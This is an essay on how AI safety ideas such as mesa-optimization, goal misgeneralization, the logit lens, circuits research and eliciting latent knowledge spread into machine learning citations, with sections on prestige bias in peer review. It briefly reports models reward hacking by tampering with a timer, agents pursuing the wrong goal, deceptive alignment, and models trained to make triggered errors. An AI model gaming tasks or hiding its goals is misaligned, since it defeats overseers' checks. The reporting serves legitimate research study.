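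Each example goes in one token. The key is the example's input, the value is its output times the step size, and the query is the new input, 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The values are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The layer's output is (3 × 0.2) + (6 × 0.4) = 3.0.

Both calculations give the same result because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and outputs to get a weight, then multiplies that weight by 3. Attention multiplies each example's input by 3 first and adds up afterwards. The researchers' version differs slightly in that it makes the values negative, reverses the sign at the end, and has an extra term for a starting weight other than 0. Their first paper averages the loss over the examples, so the same step size would give a weight of 0.5. Their later paper uses the sum, as in this example.

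A second layer can take a second step. The first layer also updates the example tokens by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each output, which leaves 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × [(1 × 1 × 3) + (2 × 2 × 3)] = 1.5, and the prediction rises to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would have reached the same prediction by moving the weight from 1.0 to 1.5, whereas the transformer changes the data from layer to layer.

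### Do trained transformers do this?

The construction proves that attention can take a gradient step, but training might still find a different solution. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on millions of small regression problems. At every training step they generated a new batch of tasks, each with its own random linear rule and, in most experiments, ten examples.

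 The layer never met exactly the same problem twice, so it could not succeed by memorising answers.

The trained layer's loss matched that of one gradient step with a well-tuned step size, and their predictions were almost identical. Different algorithms could still produce matching predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, they averaged the trained weights with their hand-built ones, and the averaged layer worked equally well. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. These results are strong evidence that the layer performs gradient descent, but they cover only one layer on one kind of problem.

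The evidence gets weaker as the models become more realistic. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched GD++, a modified version that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer model, the researchers had to tune ten extra parameters to get this match, and they could no longer average the weights without losing performance. Restoring softmax made the match with gradient descent worse. The researchers expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

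### From a label to a title

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used the borrowed word in the title of their follow-up, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. They tested whether the same thing happens when a transformer learns to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do in their initial training. Each sequence was generated by repeatedly multiplying the current state by a fixed matrix and adding some noise. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so that the transformer could not store one in its weights and would have to work it out from the sequence itself.

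Hubinger and his co-authors expected internal search to be useful when there are many variants that each need a different solution, and this is close to that case. Von Oswald and colleagues say they made their choice to prevent memorisation, and do not derive it from the 2019 argument.

A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step, which the researchers could read off its weights. For a six-layer model, they found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) instead of 3,200. The formula was hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm, so they turned to indirect evidence. A simple linear regression recovered the correct next state more accurately from the outputs of later layers, as expected if each layer moves the prediction closer to the answer. Standard transformers trained on the same sequences gave similar results. These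 models could also learn ordinary regression problems from examples in the prompt, without having been trained to do so.

The researchers then designed a new component, the mesa-layer, which fully solves the internal regression problem, while a linear attention layer takes only a single step toward the solution. Small language models with mesa-layers, trained on a large collection of English text called the Pile, predicted text better than models with linear attention and came close to standard transformers. The researchers say this is not enough to show that standard transformers use mesa-optimization.

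### What crossed over

*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* uses many terms that build on the 2019 paper, including base-optimization process, mesa-objective, mesa-parameters, mesa-gradient descent and mesa-layer. It also adopts the underlying idea that one optimizer trains a network that turns out to contain another.

The argument about misaligned goals did not carry over. The researchers hypothesize that the transformer's mesa-objective is the same as the base objective, applied to a small internal model. If so, there is no inner alignment problem. Deceptive alignment could not arise either, because the mesa-objective depends only on the current sequence and does not extend past the next weight update. The researchers knew of the original concern, but they write that they "do not wish to comment here on the possible risks" and suggest that their toy model may interest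 the AI safety community.

Their transformers may not meet the 2019 definition, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. In the one-weight example, the layer multiplies a few numbers and adds them up. The squared-error loss explains why the sum is useful, but it isn't stored anywhere in the layer, and von Oswald and colleagues say that the layer constructs its optimization problem implicitly. On a strict reading, the layer is a good rule that training found, much as a designer found the shape of the bottle cap. A stack of layers that gets closer to the best solution at each step looks more like a search. The mesa-layer fits the definition best, but its designers built in the optimization, so training didn't discover it.

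Both transformer papers use the 2019 work mainly for a definition. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* cites Hubinger and his co-authors while discussing meta-learning, an older tradition in which a system learns how to learn. Its references on meta-learning go back to 1987, and without the 2019 citation it would lose a label. The second paper would need a new title and new names for its parts, but its experiments would be the same.

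Hubinger and colleagues wrote that meta-learning seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing research. They gave as examples two papers on reinforcement learning agents that appeared to run their own learning procedures. A meta-learning researcher could therefore recognise the idea without accepting any claims about deception.

### Right reward, wrong goal

The argument about goals reached machine learning by another route, through experiments on what researchers now call goal misgeneralization. These test a situation much like the maze with red doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level,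 still skillfully avoiding obstacles. The 2019 paper had described this kind of failure in general terms, writing that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had commented on drafts of the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Like the earlier paper on reinforcement learning, it defines the failure by behaviour, as a system that remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. Neither definition requires the system to search internally, so a researcher can demonstrate the failure without first showing that a network contains an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues had thought would be hard.

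## How did a pseudonymous LessWrong post become the citation for the logit lens?

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues noted that researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network. In August 2020 nostalgebraist's LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* described an easy way to see some of it, by reading a language model's provisional guess at the next word from any of its layers, and called the method the logit lens. The post is pseudonymous, names no employer, and seems to have no arXiv version, but machine learning papers were still citing it for the method in 2026.

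### What the post did with GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. The post mostly discusses the largest version, which has a list of 1,600 numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text. Each of the model's 48 layers adds a value to each number in the list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

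The hidden state has the same length after every layer, so this final step also works on the hidden states from earlier layers. Nostalgebraist tried it on part of the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and printed the top guess at every second layer.

The early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", it showed "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, and the word in the abstract is "billion". The lens shows how the model reaches its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

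By the middle layers, the token the model would finally choose usually ranked near the top. Nostalgebraist also measured the KL divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another, between each layer's predictions and the final ones. The divergence fell smoothly through the network, except for a sudden drop at the first layer. The input seemed to vanish at once, whereas Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that resembled the input to late layers that resembled the output.

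Readers did some of the work of a reviewer. The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, since its value from A to B can differ from its value from B to A, so the sudden drop could mislead. Nostalgebraist added a section that measured from the input instead. The jump was still there but much smaller, and some input tokens kept a fairly high rank in later layers.

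The post came with code in a Colab notebook, a web page where anyone can run and edit a program. Readers could enter their own text and choose which layers to display. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a second notebook, which tried the lens on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A commenter later reported that changes to a software library it used had affected the notebook.

### The calculation

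To apply the lens at some layer, take the hidden state h and pass it through the model's final normalization, LN, which rescales the numbers to a standard size. Then multiply by the output matrix W and apply softmax:

p = softmax(W · LN(h))

For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 2), the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the rows of W are (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. Ignoring the normalization, each token's score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the state and the token's row, so A gets 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, B gets 1 and C gets 2. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, and divides each result by the total of 30.2. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

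If the state one layer earlier was (1, 0), the scores were 1, 1 and 0, and the probabilities were 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The layer in between added (0, 2) to the state, which turned a tie between A and B into a clear lead for A. People use the lens to make comparisons like this across dozens of layers and a vocabulary of thousands.

The logit lens leaves out the updates that the remaining layers would add to the state, so it shows what the model would predict if it skipped those layers.

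It isn't obvious that the lens should give readable output. *interpreting GPT* describes an imaginary model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but scrambles its hidden state differently at each layer, so it would give the same answers while the lens showed nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work this way. Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so the format tends to carry over. Training also penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Four changes of size 1 add up to a penalty of 4, compared with 16 for a single change of size 4. These are reasons to expect a stable format in most models, but they don't guarantee one.

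### Where the lens fails, and the tuned lens

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the method worked badly on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The second notebook used a variant that kept the model's last layer in the calculation, but this helped only partly.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), a team led by EleutherAI researchers, then studied the logit lens's failures systematically in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo 2.7B. On the open models BLOOM and the smallest OPT, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

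They also found that the lens is biased. Averaged over many texts, it gives some tokens much more probability than the final layer does, and others much less. This bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo. By the same measure, the final predictions of two language models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The bias matters because people tend to read the sequence of guesses as a belief that the model revises layer by layer. A rational belief should not move in a predictable direction, but a biased lens's guesses do. Someone who knew the bias could bet against the early guesses and win on average. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2007 LessWrong essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for the principle about rational belief.

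Their replacement, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The vector b stands in for the updates that later layers usually make. The logit lens sets those updates to zero. The matrix A translates the layer's format into the one the final layer uses. In the toy case, suppose this layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer. The logit lens uses (1, 2) unchanged and puts C ahead of B. A matrix that swaps the numbers gives (2, 1), which changes the scores to 3, 2 and 1 and puts B ahead of C.

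The researchers trained A and b to make the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. They did not train on the correct next word, because the lens might then have learned things about language that the model had not. The tuned lens was less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, and it also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

The practical advantage of the tuned lens was less clear. The team used both lenses to detect prompts containing a planted instruction to give a wrong answer. The tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most of them. But an existing method that uses a single middle layer did better than the tuned lens on two tasks and worse on only one.

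The tuned lens needs training for each model, which takes up to an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors, though its developers released ready-made versions for common models. The logit lens needs no training, which is probably one reason researchers still use it despite its published faults.

### Readable does not mean used

The lens can mislead about causes in two ways. A token may score highly in a middle layer even though nothing later in the network depends on it, and the model may hold information that the lens doesn't display. In the post's example of the second problem, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". The lens showed the word only in the very last layers, although the model must have had access to it earlier in some form. Nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows "some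 of what is going on, not all of it".

Testing a causal claim requires changing the hidden state and observing how the output changes. Belrose and colleagues did this for their own method, the tuned lens. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, erased each one inside the model, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In one layer of a small model, the directions that had the largest effects on the lens also tended to have the largest effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In another test, they replaced part of the hidden state and compared the resulting shifts in the lens's output and the model's output. The shifts agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

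Recent papers that use the logit lens tend to pair it with interventions. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied transformers that run the same few layers repeatedly, on the task of following a chain of relations from one entity to the last. At the position where the model gives its answer, the lens showed the correct intermediate entity after every pass, even for chains longer than any in training. When the researchers pasted in the hidden state from a different problem, the model applied the original problem's next relation to the other problem's entity, so it was using the state that the lens decoded.

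They also compared hidden states directly and found that part of the state marks whether the model has already used a given relation. When they replaced an unused relation's state with that of a used one late in a long chain, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%, and adding the missing part back restored it to 93.8%. This marker doesn't correspond to any word, so a list of likely tokens would probably not reveal it.

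In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked why language models are bad at counting letters, such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". With three possible answers, the models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. The researchers used the logit lens to track the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one, to see where in the network the correct answer lost out.

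They had located the problem with the logit lens, which takes little computation, and they used activation patching to find its cause. They ran the model on an altered prompt, with "ada" in place of "apple", inserted one piece of its internal activity from the original run, and measured how much of the original answer came back. A piece that restores nothing scores 0, and a piece that works against the correct answer scores below 0. Components in the last layers scored below 0, which was evidence that they contributed to the problem.

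### Who gets the credit

Both of these papers introduce the logit lens by name in their main text and cite only "(nostalgebraist, 2020)" for it there. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, call their use of the method "standard methodology" and give the details in an appendix. Their reference list labels the post "LessWrong post".

Lederman is a philosopher and Mahowald a linguist, both at the University of Texas at Austin. They planted a concept in two large open models by altering their hidden states, then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought. When the models said no, the lens showed that the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the planted concept. Late layers then lowered the odds again.

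These three papers show that the practice continued well into 2026, but they are too few to show how common it is. All three cite the post for a method, and each needs that method for a measurement. They rely much less on the post's text. The calculation fits on one line, and Datta and colleagues print it in full and ran their experiments with a separate software library. Most users could apply the method without reading the post, so the citation mainly gives credit.

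Academic papers helped spread the method, and Belrose and colleagues list several groups that had used it by 2023. Mor Geva and colleagues, and Guy Dar and colleagues, had applied it to a model's weights, and Danny Halawi and colleagues had used it to study how models respond to false examples in a prompt. This account comes from Belrose's team, so it doesn't show that each group used the name "logit lens" or credited the post.

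None of these groups seems to have drawn credit away from nostalgebraist. Lederman and Mahowald's reference list has no paper by Geva or by Belrose, and the other two 2026 papers cite only nostalgebraist when they introduce the lens. The tuned lens paper would have been easy to cite instead, since it has named authors, an arXiv version and a clear account of the older method. But it thanks nostalgebraist for discussions and plainly credits nostalgebraist with introducing the logit lens, so anyone who learned the method there would also have learned whom to cite.

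The name also spreads through teaching material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, has a section on the logit lens and presents the tuned lens as its successor. A teaching page from Bau Lab, a university interpretability research group, credits "an anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model. That gives the post too much credit, because it mentions other work on transformers, most of it about attention. "Anonymous" is also slightly wrong, because the post's author used a stable pseudonym. A stable pseudonym works much like a surname in a reference list, and a citation index can match it along with the title and year.

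A commenter under the post guessed that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature, but had no figures. A copy of the page from August 2026 lists more than 70 later forum posts and comments that link to it, compared with about a dozen for Krakovna's list.

### An earlier paper with the same trick

The same commenter had found an academic paper that applied a model's output layer to all its hidden layers some months before nostalgebraist did. Kao, Wu and colleagues at National Taiwan University posted *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers* to arXiv in January 2020. The commenter asked people who cite the post to cite the paper as well. Neither the tuned lens paper nor Lederman and Mahowald cite it.

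Kao's team studied BERT, a Google model that learns to predict missing words rather than the next word. They gave it complete sentences and applied its output layer to every hidden layer, with no further training. In most of the models they tried, the intermediate layers reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens. They concluded that each layer changes the input only slightly, so copying some layers to make a model deeper might do little harm. After further training, the deeper models improved by about one point on a reading comprehension test.

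The post became the standard reference even though Kao and colleagues' paper was earlier, came from a university and was on arXiv. This is probably partly because the two studied different models. In BERT the lens mostly returns the input sentence, while in GPT-2 it shows a prediction forming, and most of the large language models that researchers now want to understand are built like GPT-2. Kao and colleagues also used their observation mainly to improve BERT, whereas nostalgebraist presented a tool for looking inside models and supplied a notebook for trying it. The name may have helped too, since "the logit lens" is easier to remember than "probing by output layer", the accurate description used in Kao's paper.

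## Are essays on laboratories' own sites cited because of the laboratory?

Nostalgebraist published the logit lens without a laboratory's name attached, but much of the other self-published work that researchers cite in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by working out the computations inside it, comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of it appeared in two linked series of web articles. The Circuits thread ran in 2020 and 2021 on Distill, an online journal for interactive articles. The Transformer Circuits Thread has run since December 2021 on a site that Anthropic's researchers maintain. The citations could be due to the laboratory's name, the work itself, the people who did it or the resources they had.

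### The Circuits thread on Distill

The thread began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an article by six OpenAI researchers. They studied InceptionV1, a public network that sorts photographs into categories. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models (summarised in the article's ML Anthology entry).

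One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cars. Its input comes mainly from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The connections are strongest when the windows are above and the wheels below, so the weights show how the network recognises a car. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs. The team called this superposition, the subject of a later Anthropic report.

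Distill gave these articles much of what a conventional journal gives, including a DOI and a reference that readers can copy. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) provides a reference for the whole series, and single articles such as *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) have their own. Citing the series therefore adds nothing to any one article's citation count. *Zoom In* seems to have no arXiv version, but the ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists it. The index supplied its own summary because Distill articles have no abstracts.

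It was still an unusual kind of journal article. Goh and colleagues describe the thread as an experimental format that collects invited short articles and critical commentary. Distill was not OpenAI's own site, so the thread is only weak evidence about how researchers treat a laboratory's website. Anthropic's series is a better test because no journal published it.

### A framework for very small transformers

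Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, moved to Anthropic, where he was the last of 25 authors on the new thread's first report (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* applied the same approach to language models, starting with attention-only transformers of at most two layers.

With a single layer, they could write the model's output as a plain sum. For the token at position i, the scores for every possible next token are:

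scores(i) = U·E·t(i) + Σ A(i, j) · U·O·E·t(j)

t(j) is the token at position j. The matrix E turns a token into a hidden state, and U turns a hidden state into scores, as in the logit lens. A(i, j) is how much position i attends to position j, and O determines what information attention moves between them. The sum is over all earlier positions, and over all attention heads if there are several.

The part before the plus sign depends only on the current token, so it can learn only which words tend to follow which. The other part combines the current token with one earlier token. After "keep", a head can raise the score of "mind" when the current word is "in", and the score of "bay" when the current word is "at". But the current word affects only how much the head attends to "keep", not what the head copies from it. So a head that has learned both phrases also raises the score of "keep … in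 bay". The researchers could predict this mistake from the weights.

With two layers, a head in the first layer can mark each token with the token that came before it. A head in the second layer can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the current token is "Harry", this pair of heads predicts "Potter". The researchers called the second-layer head an induction head.

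Later work has taken much of its vocabulary from the report, including "residual stream", the term for the running hidden state that each layer reads from and adds to. In notes from April 2026, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), an interpretability student describes the framework as the foundation for everything that followed in the field. That is too strong, since the logit lens came earlier and doesn't depend on the framework, but it shows that newcomers encounter the report as a foundational work.

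The report seems to have no arXiv version, but its page provides a reference that presents it as an article in a journal named "Transformer Circuits Thread". In a bibliography it looks much like a Distill article, while papers that cite nostalgebraist may have to print "LessWrong post". This format does not help software find the report. *Data Leverage References*, a small online bibliography, copies the entry and marks it "Not found in external databases".

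### One report on arXiv and one that stayed on the site

Anthropic's researchers put some of their reports on arXiv. Elhage and 15 colleagues posted *Toy Models of Superposition* there on 21 September 2022, with a link to the web version. They trained small networks on artificial data to find out when a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose a network has to store two numbers, x and y, in a single number h, and both are usually 0 and never negative. It can set h = x − y, then recover x as ReLU(h) and y as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces any negative number with 0. If x is 0.8 and y is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both numbers correctly. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network wrongly recovers 0.3 and 0. But if each number is nonzero only 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are nonzero in only 1 in 10,000 cases, so the network halves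 the space it needs and rarely makes an error.

ReLU is essential here because without it the network would recover y as −0.8 in the easy case. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this kind of disturbance interference and explains that compressing more than a linear model can requires a nonlinear step to filter it out.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to reverse this packing in a one-layer language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If x is the activity of the layer's neurons, the autoencoder computes:

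f = ReLU(W·x + b)
x̂ = D·f + c

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those strengths. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ·Σf. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* summary reports that the method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences.

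*Towards Monosemanticity* also comes with a ready-made reference, and it too seems not to have been posted to arXiv. A few weeks earlier, five researchers outside the large AI companies had posted a paper on a very similar method to arXiv, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). It later passed peer review at a leading machine learning conference. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to existing language models and, like Anthropic's team, presented the method as an answer to superposition.

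Later papers on sparse autoencoders often cite the two works together. So a small team's paper could become a standard citation without Anthropic's name, and Anthropic's work could become one without arXiv or reviewers. Comparing the two works is not enough to measure how large an advantage each had, because the teams also ran different experiments, and Anthropic's page let readers browse every feature its team had found.

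Citation counts would be a poor way to compare *Toy Models* with the reports published only on the site. The thread's arXiv copies seem to get few citations, so an index that does not merge them with the web versions would make *Toy Models* look rarely cited. Even correct counts would be hard to compare, because the reports cover different subjects and come from different years.

### Known people without a company's site

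Some widely read pieces come from personal blogs or small non-profits. Lilian Weng published a long survey, *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, on her blog in November 2024, just after leaving OpenAI, where she had led safety research. Her blog, like Distill, provides a citation for readers to copy.

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, posted *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It describes recent models that cheated on programming and research tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. The post is valuable because it provides evidence about the latest commercial models, while Krakovna's spreadsheet covers older systems.

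The Alignment Research Center, another small non-profit, released *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as a shared Google document in December 2021. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the system can detect this, but the people watching the camera cannot. The three researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the system knows. On every case that humans can check, an honest reporter gives the same answers as a reporter that gives the answers a human observer would give, so training on those cases cannot ensure that the reporter is honest.

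A shared document is awkward to cite, but academic papers adopted both the problem and its name. Alex Mallen and colleagues put the name in the title of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in a question, then tested whether probes of the hidden states could still recover the right answer. The paper takes its central problem from the document, so the citation is more than background.

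None of these pieces appeared on a large company's site, but most of their authors were already well known. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI, and Weng's blog already had a large academic readership. The logit lens is the clearest exception. Authors can keep their reputations when they change employers, as Olah did when he took the circuits approach from OpenAI to Anthropic.

### What a name does to reviewers

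The best experiments on prestige concern peer review. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little, which he called the Matthew effect. This effect is hard to test because well-known scientists may also do better work.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups and gave each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. Only one group could see the authors' names and employers. The researchers used the other group's scores to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether the reviewers who could see names and employers favoured some papers beyond what that estimate predicted.

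When reviewers knew who wrote a paper, the odds that they would recommend accepting it were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a recommendation, coming from one of those companies would raise the chance to about 47%.

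That estimate may be too high. The two reviewers who could not see the names agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38, so their scores are a noisy measure of quality. If papers from the big companies were better, those scores would miss some of the difference, and the calculation would count the missed part as an effect of the name. *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. The experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it cannot show whether the names changed the final decisions.

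Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, held quality constant by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. At the time, Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. A finance journal sent out about 3,300 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports.

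In the cleanest comparison, the invitations to review named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Reviewers recommended rejection in 23% of reports when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's. They recommended acceptance or minor changes in 59%, 24% and 10% of reports, respectively.

This is strong evidence that a famous name can change how experts judge the same text, but it comes from one finance paper and an extreme difference in fame. Both authors worked at the same university, so the experiment shows the effect of a person's name, not an institution's. Other experiments have found much weaker effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 4,147 scientists rated abstracts, and there were only weak signs that the authors' institution or country affected the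 ratings. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments of this kind are few and can reach incompatible conclusions.

### From reviewing to citing

Reviewers judge the papers an editor sends them, while citing authors choose from the work they happen to know. A laboratory's name could therefore affect citations in two ways that review scores don't measure. It could bring a page to more people's attention, and it could reassure an author who worries that a reviewer will object to a web page in the bibliography.

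Both experiments include a step that is closer to this kind of choice. At WSDM, reviewers bid on papers after looking through titles and abstracts. Those who could see the authors had higher odds of bidding for a paper from a top university (1.13 times) or a top company (1.17 times). In the finance experiment, 38.5% of the researchers who replied agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, against 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Names seem to affect what people choose to read, but less than they affect how people judge a paper after reading it. Over hundreds of potential citing authors, a small advantage could still add up.

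Studies of citations find that company-funded papers are cited much more than others, but they cannot isolate the effect of the company's name. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers papers from ten leading AI conferences. Among those from 2018 to 2022, the median paper that acknowledged company funding had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Companies may fund university teams, so the study does not measure the effect of a company's name among the authors. Some of the difference also comes from useful products. The researchers give the example of the paper on PyTorch, a programming library from Meta that much of the field uses and therefore cites.

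Where a paper appears may also affect how often it is cited. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched papers at general machine learning conferences with the most similar papers from the same year at language-processing conferences, and found that those at the general conferences had about 75% more citations. It repeated the comparison for the 4,015 authors who publish at both kinds of conference, and concluded that the advantage comes from the venue and not from who publishes there. This is not conclusive, because authors may send their stronger papers to the general conferences. The result still raises the possibility that Anthropic's site works as a well-read venue that interpretability researchers check as they would a conference programme.

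### Better models, more staff, better pages

Laboratories also have resources that make their research better or easier to read, and authors may cite it for those reasons rather than for the laboratory's name. Computing power is the easiest of these resources to measure. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the graphics processors reported in papers from three language-processing conferences. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers that reported the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

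They then compared papers of the same year, conference and topic, adjusting for team size. Papers that used ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 points higher in citations on a 100-point scale, and hardware explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank. The analysis covers only the 2,194 conference papers that gave enough detail. Still, hardware seems to be a minor reason for companies' lead in citations.

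The laboratory is an even weaker explanation for citations of the circuits work. The researchers analyzed a public image model, transformers with one or two layers, and toy networks with artificial data. A university group could have trained any of these. The findings in METR's post, however, depended on access to the newest commercial models, which most academics could use only through a public interface, if at all.

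Anthropic's real advantage was probably people and time. *A Mathematical Framework* had 25 authors and *Towards Monosemanticity* had 24, while an independent paper on the same method as *Towards Monosemanticity* had five. Not all the Anthropic authors worked full time on one report, and some built the company's general tools, but few academic groups could put that much work into a web page.

The extra staff also let the team put more work into presentation. The team published *A Mathematical Framework* with YouTube videos that go into more detail than the paper, according to the LessWrong post *Transformer Circuits*. Good presentation probably doesn't explain the paper's success, though, because the paper itself is hard to read. Neel Nanda, one of its main authors, calls it "very long and dense and at times confusing" in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,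 and he recorded himself reading through it for three hours to help people follow it. Most readers would give up on a paper that hard if they had never heard of its authors, so the names may have mattered most in persuading people to finish it.

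## Does an arXiv version make the difference?

Almost anyone can try to put a paper on arXiv, including unknown authors with no well-known laboratory behind them. In August 2022, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum urged alignment researchers to do this more often. Readers replied with the hours they had spent, the citations they had received and some unexpected rejections. Their comments are a rare record of what happens when someone turns a forum post into an arXiv paper.

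### The case for posting

The post gives several reasons. People can find arXiv papers through Google Scholar, and newsletters and filtering tools that cover each day's new arXiv papers bring in more readers. An arXiv paper also has a record that collects citations, and the post argues that early citations lead to later ones because people are more likely to read a paper that others have already cited. An arXiv version establishes who had an idea first, whereas someone might build a little on a forum post and claim the whole idea. A machine learning paper also looks more credible if it cites arXiv than if it cites LessWrong.

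Machine learning researchers do seem to cite arXiv papers without hesitation. *please follow the rules for arr acl papers* (2026), a blog post about submissions to language-processing conferences, complains that many researchers, especially students, cite the arXiv version of a paper even when a peer-reviewed version exists. It also quotes the 2026 author guidelines of CVPR, a computer vision conference, which tell authors to look for the published version and cite that.

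A commenter who used to write evidence summaries for decision makers in industry and government said that these summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases did not index.

The post said that most LessWrong posts should stay where they are and that arXiv suits research with an audience beyond the forum. Its examples of work that should have been on arXiv included Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*. It listed *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's shared document, as a less certain case.

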